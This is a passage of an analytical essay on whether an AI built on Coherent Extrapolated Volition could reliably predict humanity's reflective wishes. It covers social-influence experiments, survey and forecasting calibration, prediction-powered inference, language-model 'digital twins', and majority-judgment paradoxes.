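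His explanation is that people can follow the crowd a good deal without following it enough to preserve an accidental lead. Suppose only 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but 95% of the first choosers happen to pick it. If the next group compromises halfway between its own preferences and the crowd's, 55% of them choose A. That brings the overall figure down to 75%, so the group after that feels less pressure and fewer than half of its members choose A. As this continues, the lead disappears, even though each group is still partly copying the crowd.

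Van de Rijt then ran a longer experiment on seven choices, mostly matters of taste such as which of two pieces of art people liked more. In one version, 3,500 people took part and the less appealing option started with a fake lead of about 110 choices to 10. The more appealing option ended up ahead in every trial.

Correction can be extremely slow, though. Suppose we change the urn so that a tenth of newcomers think for themselves, with an 80% chance of choosing A, and the rest copy. The share holding A eventually approaches 80% whatever happens at the start. But if the first ten people all choose B, the expected share holding A is still only about 70% after eight billion people.

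Macy and colleagues looked for correction in their own data and found no sign that the worlds were converging, although they couldn't rule out convergence over a longer run. In *The marginal majority effect* (2026), Gelastopoulos, Analytis, van de Rijt and colleagues explain the conflicting results by how people respond to a narrow lead. They compare $d$, the difference between two options' chances of being chosen when equally popular, with $M$, the jump in an option's chance when it moves from just behind to just ahead. If $M$ is greater than $d$, the less appealing option can keep a lead permanently.

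For example, suppose that 45% of people choose A and 55% choose B when the two are level, which makes $d$ 10 points, and suppose that $M$ is 20 points. If people respond only to which option is ahead, A attracts 55% of newcomers whenever it leads and 35% whenever it trails. Both situations sustain themselves, so A's final share will be about 55% or about 35%. By the researchers' formula, A has at least a 13% chance of staying ahead. A's average share across possible histories lies between the two outcomes, so a forecast of that average would be wrong in every history.

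Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on 55 questions from three experiments, including van de Rijt's and Macy's. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one world on 28 of the 29 questions where $M$ was greater than $d$, and on 5 of the 26 where it wasn't. They estimated $M$ and $d$ from the same data, so this is stronger evidence that the rule fits these results than that it predicts new ones. A smaller test on separate data gave broadly similar results.

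The rule is reassuring when 80% of people would accept a proposition on their own. Then $d$ is 60 points, and since $M$ and $d$ cannot add up to more than 100, $M$ is at most 40. A narrow accidental lead therefore isn't enough to guarantee that the minority view can win. The minority view could still win if social pressure kept growing steeply with the size of the majority.

But correction determines only which side ends up ahead. If $d$ is 60 points, $M$ is 20 and people respond only to who is leading, the majority settles at 90%. This answer is definite, but a forecaster who worked out what each person would conclude alone and added up the results would miss it by ten points.

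These experiments are a poor guide to how often accidents would survive decades of reflection. Participants made quick choices about songs they had never heard and statements chosen for being unfamiliar. Extrapolated people would know far more, and people tend to copy less when they are confident in their own judgement. They would also have years to notice that they had followed a crowd. But the participants never met, and Salganik and colleagues expected influence to be far stronger in real markets, with their advertising and critics. Years of growing up together would also give people time to build schools and loyalties around an early lead. Identical populations can clearly reach different outcomes, but nobody has tested how often this happens when whole societies develop separately for decades.

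### Choosing among several end states

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised the problem in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, an August 2005 post to the SL4 mailing list. He supposed that very intelligent minds tend to settle into one of a few end states, and that which one a person reaches depends on the environment where they learn and develop. He asked whether the machine should then choose the end state that most people would reach, averaged over all plausible environments, but he was not at all comfortable with that.

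The average depends on how much weight each environment gets. Suppose 60% of people reach end state A in one environment and the rest reach B, while in another environment only 30% reach A. If the two environments count equally, B wins by 55% to 45%. If the first counts three times as much, A wins by 52.5% to 47.5%, even though the people are the same. Somebody has to choose the weights, and there are no records of how often each environment occurs, because nobody actually grows up in them.

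Goertzel also imagined giving more power to the Last Judge, who in the 2004 essay would inspect the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it. In his version, the judge could also divide the universe among the end states in proportion to their probabilities. But perhaps people in none of the end states would want a divided universe, or only those in the judge's own end state would, and that state might have a probability of 3.2%.

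Goertzel's alternative was to repeat the procedure until successive results substantially agreed. Humanity would study the first extrapolator's results, a second machine would extrapolate the people who had studied them, and so on. He presented this mainly for intellectual stimulation and amusement, though he liked that it kept living people involved. But agreement between rounds would be weak evidence that the answer was right. In Macy and colleagues' experiments, telling people which way their party leaned made them more likely to lean that way. An official forecast of humanity's wishes could produce agreement in the same way.

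### Does one person have a single informed verdict?

The discussion so far has assumed that each person has a definite final view, even if it depends on other people. Philosophers questioned this assumption before CEV existed, when they debated theories on which a person's good is whatever they would want for themselves if fully informed.

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argued that comparing possible lives properly requires knowing what each is like from the inside, and that no one person can know this about all of them. Some lives depend on not knowing about the others. Someone who grew up in a closed religious community and never considered leaving has an experience that a well-travelled adviser can't share. The adviser could live the lives one after another, but the order might affect the verdict. Erasing the adviser's memory between lives avoids the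 order problem, but then it is unclear how the adviser should combine the memories at the end. Sobel also worried that a fully informed self might see the real person's life the way most people would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the real person would be better off dead.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati argued that what people take from information depends on their temperament and concerns, so no neutral version of a person could appreciate everything. Changing someone enough to appreciate every possible life might produce a stranger, whose preferences would have no obvious authority over the original person.

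If Sobel is right that order matters, a person might accept a proposition after learning things in one order and reject it after learning the same things in another. A forecaster could still estimate the probability that the person would agree, averaged over the possible orders. Across a population, the effects of order would largely cancel if different people learned things in different orders. But if a machine imagined eight billion people all learning things in the same order, its choice of order would shift their answers in the same direction and introduce an error they all shared.

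Averaging does not answer Rosati's point about authority, because the point is not statistical. The 2004 essay's partial reply is that a person's volition should include only the desires and aspects of their personality that they would want included. This works for Fred, who hopes to outgrow his hatred, but less well for choices about which people have no wishes. Few people, for example, have a view about the order in which an imagined self should read moral philosophy.

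### Disagreements that reflection might not remove

Even if each person had a single informed verdict, different people's verdicts might conflict. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) criticise the idea that a society has some deep, perhaps hidden, objective that everyone's better self would endorse, and that all disagreement ultimately comes from misunderstanding. They cite the 2004 essay as an example of this idea. They think societies function despite conflicts that nobody can argue away, because people share ways of resolving or preventing them. If so, aiming for a common objective could end with one group imposing its values on others.

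In their account, much of what people consider appropriate is also arbitrary. A convention can persist just because people have followed it before, much as a split in the Pólya urn does. There may be no fact about which convention a reflective humanity would choose, apart from which one it happened to start with. People could still agree that they need some convention, as drivers agree that they should all use the same side of the road, whichever side that is.

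The criticism is too strong as a description of CEV. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was a single grand theory of morality for everyone to find. He claimed only that idealising people would remove some of the uncertainty about what they want. For example, someone torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. He accepted that idealising people could also add uncertainty, since doubt about what kind of person to become might affect millions of other decisions. In deliberative polls, opinions similarly converge on some questions and spread out on others.

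The essay also allows the extrapolation to leave out some kinds of influence. Yudkowsky wanted to include the social forces that make people nicer, but thought CEV might leave out others, such as a search for the most appealing trash television. Leaving out the kinds of influence that magnify early accidents could make the answer more definite. But the extrapolated people are supposed to decide what to leave out, and their decision could depend on what has already influenced them.

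Where the extrapolation still diverges, the machine should leave options open and wait for humanity to decide. This is a better reply to Leibo and colleagues than promising that people would agree. It also answers Goertzel, because the machine would act only on conclusions that people reach in nearly all the possible histories, and would not have to pick the most popular end state. Some wishes probably hold across nearly all of those histories, such as the wish not to be turned into paperclips by an AI. It is hard to think of an order of reading, or a first speaker, that would make most people give up that wish.

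The rule works less well when waiting is itself harmful. Yudkowsky cited people ageing and growing weaker as an example of a background rule of the present world, and he strongly opposed it. If humanity's possible conclusions about ageing diverged, leaving the question open would mean that people kept dying of old age until humanity decided.

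## Can a stated confidence of 99 per cent be trusted?

If humanity's possible answers to a question diverge, a machine can leave the question open only if it detects the divergence. If it reports 99% confidence when 60% would be right, it will act when it should wait. The 2004 essay gives the example of a forecast that the population share lies between 78% and 82%. The stated confidence in that forecast could be wrong, as well as the interval.

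A forecaster is calibrated if claims made with 99% confidence turn out to be right 99% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, since anyone who always answers "between 0% and 100%" will never be wrong. Checking calibration takes many forecasts with known results, because even a calibrated forecaster who is 99% sure will occasionally be wrong.

### How many results it takes

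If a forecaster's claims fail 1% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that $n$ claims in a row are all right is $0.99^n$. This first falls below 5% at 299 claims:

$$0.99^{299}\approx0.0495.$$

Someone who checks about 300 claims and finds no mistakes can say with 95 per cent confidence that such claims are wrong at most 1 per cent of the time. Someone who finds one mistake needs to have checked 473 claims to say the same.

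The test is hard to pass, because a forecaster who is right exactly 99% of the time should expect three mistakes in 300 claims and has only a one in twenty chance of making none. Detecting overconfidence takes far fewer claims. A forecaster who states 99% confidence but is right 80% of the time will probably make a mistake within the first four claims.

All of this assumes that the claims fail independently. Three hundred forecasts about one election night could all be wrong for the same reason. A good test record is also weak evidence of accuracy on questions unlike those in the test, for example if the test covered parental leave and the new question is how to design an AI's value-setting process.

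Nobody will ever observe the result of a perfect extrapolation, so a machine's stated confidence in its prediction of one can't be checked against results. Yudkowsky hoped to frame the problem so that estimating the answer would be a purely factual matter, which a machine could settle by ordinary reasoning about probabilities. Physicists are confident about the temperature at the centre of the Sun, though nobody will ever measure it directly, because their theories have passed so many tests elsewhere. A machine with an equally well-tested theory of human minds might deserve similar trust. But the theory would have to hold far outside the conditions in which anyone had tested it, and even forecasters who see their results often state too little uncertainty.

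### Narrow intervals around wrong answers

A poll's published margin of error usually covers only chance variation in who ends up in the sample. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (2018), Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared thousands of American polls from the last weeks of campaigns with the election results. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what the margins implied. If errors are normally distributed and twice as large as a pollster assumes, a stated 99% confidence interval will contain the true value only about 80% of the time.

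Polls of the same election also tended to miss in the same direction, by about two points on average, so combining them didn't remove the error. *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (2016) allows for this by giving each election an error that all its pollsters share, in addition to each pollster's habitual bias. Forecasters can estimate the usual size of such errors from the results of past elections.

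A much larger failure occurred during the COVID-19 pandemic, when two very large surveys overestimated how many American adults had received a first dose of vaccine. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley and colleagues, 2021) compared the surveys' estimates with the doses that state and local offices reported to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By May 2021, the estimate from a survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, was 17 percentage points too high. The estimate from the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per round, was 14 points too high.

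With 250,000 randomly chosen people, a 99% interval would extend only about a quarter of a percentage point on either side of the estimate. An error of 17 points is larger than the typical error from asking nine people at random. A third survey, by Axios and Ipsos, had only about 1,000 respondents a week but recruited them more carefully and came much closer to the official figures.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng had explained how this can happen in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018). If $n$ people out of a population of $N$ respond, the error in the average is exactly

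$$\text{error}=r\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population and $r$ is the correlation between responding and the answer itself. In a random sample, $r$ is close to zero and shrinks as the population grows. In a sample of volunteers it need not shrink. With about 255 million American adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32, so a correlation of only 0.011 produces an error of 17 points.

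Such a tiny correlation can reflect a big difference in behaviour, because almost nobody responds. Suppose that 55% of adults had received a dose, and that vaccinated people were twice as likely as unvaccinated people to take the survey. The survey would then report 71%. Collecting more responses in the same way would narrow the interval around 71% without moving the estimate closer to 55%.

Meng's own example was the 2016 presidential election. If the correlation between responding to a survey and supporting Donald Trump were 0.005, a sample of 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

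Researchers discovered the vaccine surveys' errors because health offices had counted the doses. Bradley and colleagues call these counts a rare external benchmark. The same surveys also asked people whether they were willing to be vaccinated, which no office counts. A machine extrapolating volitions would have no count to check its predictions against. It could also simulate billions of people, and if it treated them as a random sample, it could make its confidence intervals arbitrarily narrow.

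Polls and vaccine surveys at least measure the present. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), by the Forecasting Collaborative, tested whether social scientists can predict how societies change. In two tournaments, teams received past data and made monthly forecasts of trends such as political polarisation, life satisfaction, and racial bias. On average, their forecasts were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as assuming the latest figure would stay the same, or than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public.

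The forecasts began in spring 2020, and the pandemic made that an unusual year to predict. The comparison also measures accuracy rather than calibration, and a forecaster can be inaccurate and know it. Still, the comparison suggests that existing social science can't supply the tested theory of changing values that a machine would need to justify 99% confidence, so the machine would have to develop a better theory.

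### Correcting a model with human answers

Statisticians do have ways to get trustworthy intervals from untrustworthy models. One is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. A researcher has a model's predictions for a large number of people, $N$, and real answers from a smaller random sample of $n$ people. The estimate of the population's average answer is

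$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde x_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i-f(x_i)\big].$$

The first term is the average prediction. In the second, $y_i$ is a person's real answer and $f(x_i)$ is the model's prediction for that person, so the term measures the model's average error and corrects for it.

For example, suppose a model predicts that 70% of 100,000 people support a proposal. Researchers then ask 500 randomly chosen people, and 79% of them say yes. The model had predicted 69% for those 500, so it was 10 points too low. Adding 10 points to the original 70% gives an estimate of 80%.

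The 99% interval for this estimate is

$$\hat\theta\pm2.576\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the model's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of its predictions. If the model explains a quarter of the variance in people's answers, the margin is 4.1 points. The 500 answers alone would give an estimate of 79% with a margin of 4.7 points.

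The correction removes the average error that makes digital twins unreliable, but most of the precision comes from the human answers. If a model explains only about 5% of the variance, as digital twins do for differences between individuals, the margin in this example falls from 4.7 points to 4.6. Estimating a share near 80% to within two points would require about 2,520 people with such a model and 2,650 without it.

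A model can widen the interval if its errors vary more than people's answers do. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) describes a later version of the method that prevents this in large samples by adjusting how much weight the predictions get.

The interval is trustworthy because $y_i$ is the answer the researcher wants to know. If the target is what people would think after reflection, $y_i$ has to be their answer after reflection, and nobody has those answers. Using present answers instead gives a valid interval for present opinion. Suppose that a tenth of the population would move from no to yes after thinking longer. The share after reflection would be 90%, but the method would still give 80%, plus or minus four points, and interviewing more people would only narrow the interval around 80%.

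A researcher might measure the model's error in one population and apply the same correction to another. Wang and colleagues did this with a 2020 study by Moore-Berg and colleagues of how American Democrats and Republicans see each other. They took a correction from that study's respondents and applied it to the digital twins of people who had not taken part. They warn that this requires extra assumptions about how similar the two groups are and how stable the model's errors are, so they don't present the corrected results as confirmed for the new group. Applying a correction from people today to the same people after fifty years of reflection would require much stronger assumptions.

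### How many people is a model worth?

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) offers a method that needs no human answers to the new question itself. It addresses a problem that the vaccine surveys share. If 40% of people would say yes to a question but a model answers yes 60% of the time, an interval based on a handful of simulated answers is too wide to be useful, and one based on thousands narrows around 60% and misses the true 40%. Some number of simulated answers in between gives an interval whose stated confidence can be trusted.

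To find it, the researchers use similar questions that real people have already answered.

1. The model answers each of these questions many times, playing people with varied backgrounds.
2. For each possible number of simulated answers, the researchers compute an interval for every question and count how often it misses the human average.
3. They choose the largest number at which misses are still rare enough.
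4. The model answers the new question that number of times, and the researchers report the resulting interval.

The chosen number also measures how good the model is. Huang and colleagues compare a model to a call centre that secretly employs a few people picked at random and connects each caller to one of them. Even a million calls would reveal only what those few people think. After an adjustment for the extra width built into the intervals, the chosen number estimates how many people the call centre employs.

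They tested eight models on 385 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center's American panel and 412 school mathematics questions. GPT-4o did best on the opinion questions, where it was as informative as a sample of about 58 people. On the mathematics questions, the models had to predict how often pupils would answer correctly, and all eight were only as informative as a sample of about 20 people or fewer. The newest model tested, GPT-5 mini, dates from 2025, so current models may do better. But for a share of 80%, a random sample of 58 people gives a 99% interval from about 66% to 94%, which is seven times as wide as the interval in the 2004 essay.

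The intervals were reliable at confidence levels from 80% to 95% on questions that the researchers had held back. The researchers did not test 99%, which would be much harder to guarantee. Their simplest theorem allows actual coverage to fall short of the stated confidence by about $\sqrt{2/m}$ when $m$ questions have human answers. With the 231 opinion questions they used to choose the number, the shortfall could be as large as nine percentage points, so the theorem guarantees only about 90% for an interval labelled 99%. Reducing the possible shortfall to one point would take 20,000 questions. These are worst cases, and actual performance can be better.

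The guarantee also depends on the question being drawn at random from the same collection. A machine following CEV would instead act on propositions with high predicted agreement, which will include more than their share of overestimates. Suppose a machine makes forecasts about 10,000 propositions and 100 of its intervals miss the true value, as its 99% confidence implies. If it acts on 500 of the propositions and these include 50 of the misses, a tenth of its actions will be based on a false claim.

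Even the basic guarantee cannot be obtained for extrapolation. Huang and colleagues' method requires human answers to similar questions, and prediction-powered inference requires human answers to the same question. To predict the volition of humanity, either method would need answers from people who had finished reflecting.

### Deliberative polls as a substitute

Deliberative polls come closest to giving reflective answers. A forecaster could predict an interval for each result in many such polls and measure how often the results fell within those intervals.

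Uncorrected intervals can be far too narrow. Jang and colleagues simulated the 2017 poll on South Korea's nuclear reactors using six models, with 498 agents per model. If each model's agents were a random sample of the public, a 99% interval for the final share in favour of construction would extend about six points either way. Every model was off by at least 10 points, so all six intervals would have missed the actual share. A forecaster who calibrated against this result would use far wider intervals.

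However, there are too few polls to justify 99% confidence. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run over 150, about half the number of independent results needed. Each poll asks many questions, but the same participants answer them after reading the same briefings, so a forecaster's errors on those questions are likely to be related. The results are also too imprecise to show whether a forecast was within two points of the truth, even in a poll as large as America in One Room.

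A good record on one kind of question might not carry over to another. Wali and Tayyab found that their five models failed in different ways, mostly on questions connected to political identity. A correction based on tax policy might not help with those questions. Moral questions about what humanity should become are probably even further from the subjects people have deliberated on.

Longer deliberation would help. Yudkowsky's ideal includes having someone sit down and think for a year, which living people can do. Researchers could pay a random sample to spend a year studying and discussing a question, then use their answers in prediction-powered inference. If enough of the people invited took part, this would give a valid interval for what the population would think after such a year. But people willing to give up a year probably differ from those who are not, and the same kind of difference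 biased the vaccine surveys. A year is also much shorter than the fifty years of growing up that Yudkowsky mentioned.

### Predicting moral change from the past

Researchers can use historical data to test predictions over longer periods. If a model with information only up to some date can predict how values changed over the following decades, with well-calibrated intervals, there might be reason to place some trust in its predictions about future decades.

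Ghenis (2026) tried this in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* with 16 questions from the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972. In one test, GPT-4o received past figures for the share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations, which had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. It forecast 69% for 2024, but the actual figure was 55%. Repeating the 2021 figure would have halved the error. According to *Society in Silico*, Ghenis's online book, every model failed to predict the decline.

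Some of that fall may be due to the survey's move from face-to-face interviews to mainly online questionnaires, rather than a change in values. People may be more candid about sensitive subjects when no interviewer is present. The recorded result can therefore be wrong by several points, which is another difficulty with using history to test calibration.

Models did better over a longer period. Forecasting from 2010 to 2024, they were off by 6.4 points on average, compared with 9.2 for a forecast of no change. But all the models were trained on data extending to at least September 2021, which probably covered much of the change they were supposed to predict, and telling a model to act as if it were 2010 doesn't remove what it learned from that data.

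Ghenis also asked for 90% intervals and proposed checking how many contained the result. With only 16 questions, even a perfect score would support only the claim that such intervals are right at least 83% of the time. That figure also assumes the questions are independent, which they are not, because attitudes to premarital sex, same-sex relations and abortion share some causes.

Training a model only on old texts is a better way to keep later knowledge out. One such model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from English-language books, newspapers and other documents published up to the end of 1930. *Introducing talkie* reports the probability the model assigns to the words in short descriptions of historical events. This probability falls for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. The measurement does not test whether the model's confidence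 about values is justified.

Even then, it is difficult to keep later text out of the training data. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* notes that a book from 1925 may include later additions. A few of these could make a model seem far better at predicting the future than it is.

A more basic problem is that nobody knows what the public thought in 1930, since regular scientific opinion polling began only a few years later. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) found that talking to talkie made people today less inclined to believe that morality has declined. They caution that a conversation with such a model doesn't establish what people of its period believed. Published texts come disproportionately from people who had the education and opportunity to write them, so the model might misrepresent what the public believed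 in 1930 as well as mispredict how those beliefs changed.

Later polls could still be used to score the forecasts of a model from 1930. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% in 2021. A researcher could ask the model for an interval for each figure, and do the same for many other questions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which presents a model with an earlier cutoff, suggests a similar future use, in which researchers give the model information about later events and see how it reacts.

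*ProgressGym* (2024) set up a broader version of the task, with 18 models trained on texts from nine centuries. One of its challenges is to predict the next stage of moral change from the earlier ones. But another language model, rather than surveys of people, represents the later stage, so a good score would show that an algorithm can predict what a model absorbs from later texts.

Success at any of these tests would be impressive, but historical change differs from reflection. Most of the Americans who answered Gallup in 2021 had not answered in 1958. Some of the change came from older people dying and younger ones growing up in a different society, and some perhaps from wealth, war or television. Extrapolation is meant to predict what the people of 1958 would have concluded with more knowledge and time. Their answer might have been close to 94%, but we can't confirm that from the 2021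 poll.

### Models that must leave something out

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky worried that forbidding the machine to create sentient simulations might systematically bias its results. The machine would have to leave out whatever turns a model of a person into a person. This error would be especially hard to find, because nobody knows what that is and so nobody can tell which predictions would be less accurate without it.

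Suppose the restricted models leave out part of what lets people change through grief or love, and 5% of humanity would come to accept some proposition only through such an experience. If the true share who would accept it is 80%, the models will predict 75%. Because all the models have the same gap, their predictions will agree, and the machine may report a narrow interval that excludes the true share.

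The machine cannot check its restricted models against complete simulations, because the restriction forbids those. It could instead use the models to predict how real people will change over several years, then see whether the predictions were correct. That would be a good test for bias about grief, love and other things that people live through, but it would not reveal a bias that appears only when people know and understand far more than anyone does now.

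Yudkowsky's instruction to stop when the extrapolation becomes too chaotic doesn't help here either, because it is triggered by spread and muddle, which a bias doesn't necessarily increase. Leaving out part of what makes people differ could even reduce the apparent spread, much as digital twins give less varied answers than the people they represent.

The essay gives the question of what makes a simulation sentient as an example of one that the restriction might block. The machine needs at least a cautious answer before it starts, to determine which models it may run. People thinking about this question draw heavily on their own experience of being conscious, which the permitted models would lack. If those models wrongly predicted that a reflective humanity would see no harm in detailed simulations of people, the successor process could allow the simulations that the restriction exists to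 prevent.

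## What does predicted agreement of about 80 per cent justify?

Suppose the models leave out nothing important, and between 78% and 82% of humanity really would accept some proposition after reflection. Of eight billion people, at least 1.44 billion still would not. They might hardly care, or they might find the proposition monstrous. The population share is the same in both cases, but under the design in the 2004 essay, the machine would treat the two cases differently.

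### Strength, muddle and vetoes

In Yudkowsky's account, coherence increases as more people agree, and as they hold their wishes with stronger emotions or more settled reasons. It decreases as more people disagree, although muddled opposition counts for less. He suggested that a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%, so coherence is not a simple majority vote.

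Yudkowsky gave no formula for weighing people's wishes, but a simple weighted sum shows why 80% support may not settle a question. If each wish counts in proportion to its strength, 80% in favour and 20% against balance when the opponents feel four times as strongly as the supporters. Yudkowsky also wanted coherence to be easier to counter than to create. If the machine gives objections double weight for that reason, the opponents need to feel only twice as strongly.

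The forecaster has to predict strength and muddle as well as the share of supporters. Strength is especially hard because adding it up across people requires a common scale, while counting supporters requires only a yes or no from each person. Someone who calls a change unbearable may mind it no more than someone who calls it a pity. A model that makes people look too much alike, as digital twins do, could also make a passionate minority look lukewarm.

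The essay also requires less agreement for the machine to prevent something than to make something specific happen. Yudkowsky imagined an 80% probability that humanity's distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thought this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) notes a similarity to his own proposal, in which an AI would give unhappiness more weight than happiness.

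Caution of this kind makes sense when predictions are unreliable, because people can often revisit a mistaken veto but may be unable to undo a mistaken project. However, the wording of a proposal doesn't show whether it is a veto or a project. "Prevent all deaths from ageing" sounds like a veto, yet it would change almost everything about how people live. The essay's test is how narrow a range of futures the machine would rule out or steer towards. Ending ageing would rule out most of the futures people now expect, so by this test it is closer to steering, and predicted agreement of 80% might not be enough to justify it.

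Yudkowsky never said how much agreement would be enough. He moved these rules out of the first procedure because they might make it too hard to move on from the programmers' first solution. He thought a strong enough win might require rewriting the whole procedure rather than producing a compromise. The essay therefore has no settled rule for what 80% agreement permits, even if the machine can also determine how strongly everyone feels.

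### Majorities that contradict one another

The popular propositions that a machine acts on may also be inconsistent with one another. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a safety measure, such as a guard against electrocution. Each employee will support the sacrifice only if they think the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

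| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee's judgments are consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for the sacrifice and a majority rejects the sacrifice itself. If the group votes only on the reasons and then draws the conclusion, it will adopt a policy that none of its members supports. List and Pettit prove that no systematic procedure that meets a few undemanding conditions, including majority voting, can always turn consistent individual judgments into consistent collective ones.

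Larger majorities reduce the problem. Suppose that 78% of people accept each of four propositions. Then 22% reject each one, so at most 88% reject at least one of the four, and at least 12% accept them all. If even one of those people is consistent, the four propositions must be consistent too. More generally, if a share $s$ of people accept each of $k$ propositions, the share who accept all of them is at least

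$$1-k(1-s),$$

which is above zero whenever $s>(k-1)/k$. List (2006), in *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, proves that nothing lower will do, because propositions with support at or below that threshold can contradict one another even when every individual is consistent.

| Share accepting each proposition | Most propositions guaranteed to be consistent | Minimum share accepting all of them |
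|---|---|---|
| 78% | 4 | 12% |
| 80% | 4 | 20% |
| 82% | 5 | 10% |
| 95% | 19 | 5% |
| 99% | 99 | 1% |

Five propositions can each have exactly 80% support and still be incompatible. Suppose a town is considering four building projects and a spending limit that covers only three. A different fifth of the residents rejects each project, and the remaining fifth rejects the limit. Each proposal has 80% support and no resident holds contradictory views, but the town can't adopt all five. Five forecasts like the essay's could therefore all be correct without showing whether the propositions were compatible.

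The guarantee depends on how the propositions are connected, not on how many there are. If no contradiction needs more than four propositions, 78% support for each proposition keeps a list of any length consistent. But longer lists usually allow more complicated contradictions, and List points out that the required majority then approaches unanimity. He suggests it may be more realistic to aim to avoid blatant contradictions among a few propositions, since even an ordinary person's beliefs are probably inconsistent somewhere.

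Some inconsistency in people's views is tolerable too. If four propositions each have 78% support, at least 12% of humanity accepts all four. If the propositions contradicted one another, all of those people would be contradicting themselves. So if fewer than 12% of people contradict themselves about the four propositions, the propositions are consistent with one another.

Even if the propositions are consistent, people might not support acting on them together. Suppose people would approve of an action only if they accepted all four premises behind it. Each premise could have 78% support while the action had only 12%. A machine that reasoned correctly from humanity's most popular principles could then do something that 88% of humanity would reject. To avoid this, the machine would have to predict what people would think of the action itself.

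### People who lose the vote

Yudkowsky considered the possibility that he would turn out to be among the 5% of humanity whose extrapolated philosophy was pure libertarianism. By building CEV, he would then have given up his one chance to free people from the majority. He wrote that this would be better than being dead, and that he didn't know enough now to make the choice for everyone.

Yudkowsky used infants to argue that overruling an individual volition might sometimes be right. A six-month-old may have no wish to become an adult human, though its parents want it to. An AI that faithfully extrapolated only the baby's volition might turn the baby into something its parents would mourn. Yudkowsky thought that most people, if their volitions were extrapolated, might want to prevent this, but he accepted that a later civilisation might disagree.

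Yudkowsky's most worrying case involves a majority of exactly 80%. Suppose only 20% of people care about fairness. The other 80% might pass a rule that lets anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating and torturing innocent sentient beings, because the majority would lose nothing by it. They might also vote to exclude the 20% from later decisions. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that most people had no wish to be better, but he called his evidence for this worthless and accepted the outcome as a real possibility.

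The rules on strength would help here if they were still in force. The 20% would presumably object strongly to torture, while many of the 80% would have little reason to care whether the proposition passed. The proposition might then not count as coherent, although it would easily win a vote. But the same rules would give extra weight to a minority with strong views about how other people should live.

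Christian Rovner, who questioned Yudkowsky about the proposal, was uncomfortable that it didn't rule out such coercion. Yudkowsky answered that a machine can learn about inalienable rights only from the people who believe in them, and that programmers who wrote in their own list of rights would be taking over the world. He guessed that the successor process would include a bill of rights. Until then, the programmers could switch the machine off, perhaps on the advice of a Last Judge, but could not adjust its conclusions. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts with different starting points.

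An off switch is a reasonable defence against a monstrous outcome. It is less useful if the outcome would be good for most people and bad for a small minority, because the judge would have to give up all the benefits to prevent the harm.

Another questioner, Samantha Atkins, suggested that the best volition might belong to a rare individual or group. Yudkowsky replied that extrapolation is supposed to make everyone wiser, and that programmers who chose humanity's leaders by their own definition of wisdom would be taking over the world by proxy. Selecting whose volition to extrapolate would also make agreement less informative. A panel of Nobel laureates might well agree more often than humanity as a whole, but this could be because the programmers had chosen similar people.

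A random sample would avoid that bias, and about 2,650 people would be enough for the essay's interval. But it could miss small groups entirely. A minority of one person in 10,000 has about 800,000 members worldwide, and there is roughly a three-in-four chance that the sample would include none of them. The machine would then have no direct evidence of how strongly they objected.

It could instead give each person their own wishes, and perhaps their own world. Yudkowsky opposed this as a starting point mainly because it would be hard to reverse. Separating people also doesn't settle disputes about third parties, such as what should happen to the infant or whether someone may create victims in a private world.

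### What patients would have wanted

Doctors already have to act on predictions of what people would want. When a patient can't make decisions and has left no instructions, most American states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a close relative. The surrogate is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, describe their 2006 review of 16 studies that tested surrogates' predictions. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their surrogates separately guessed the answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve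 accuracy.

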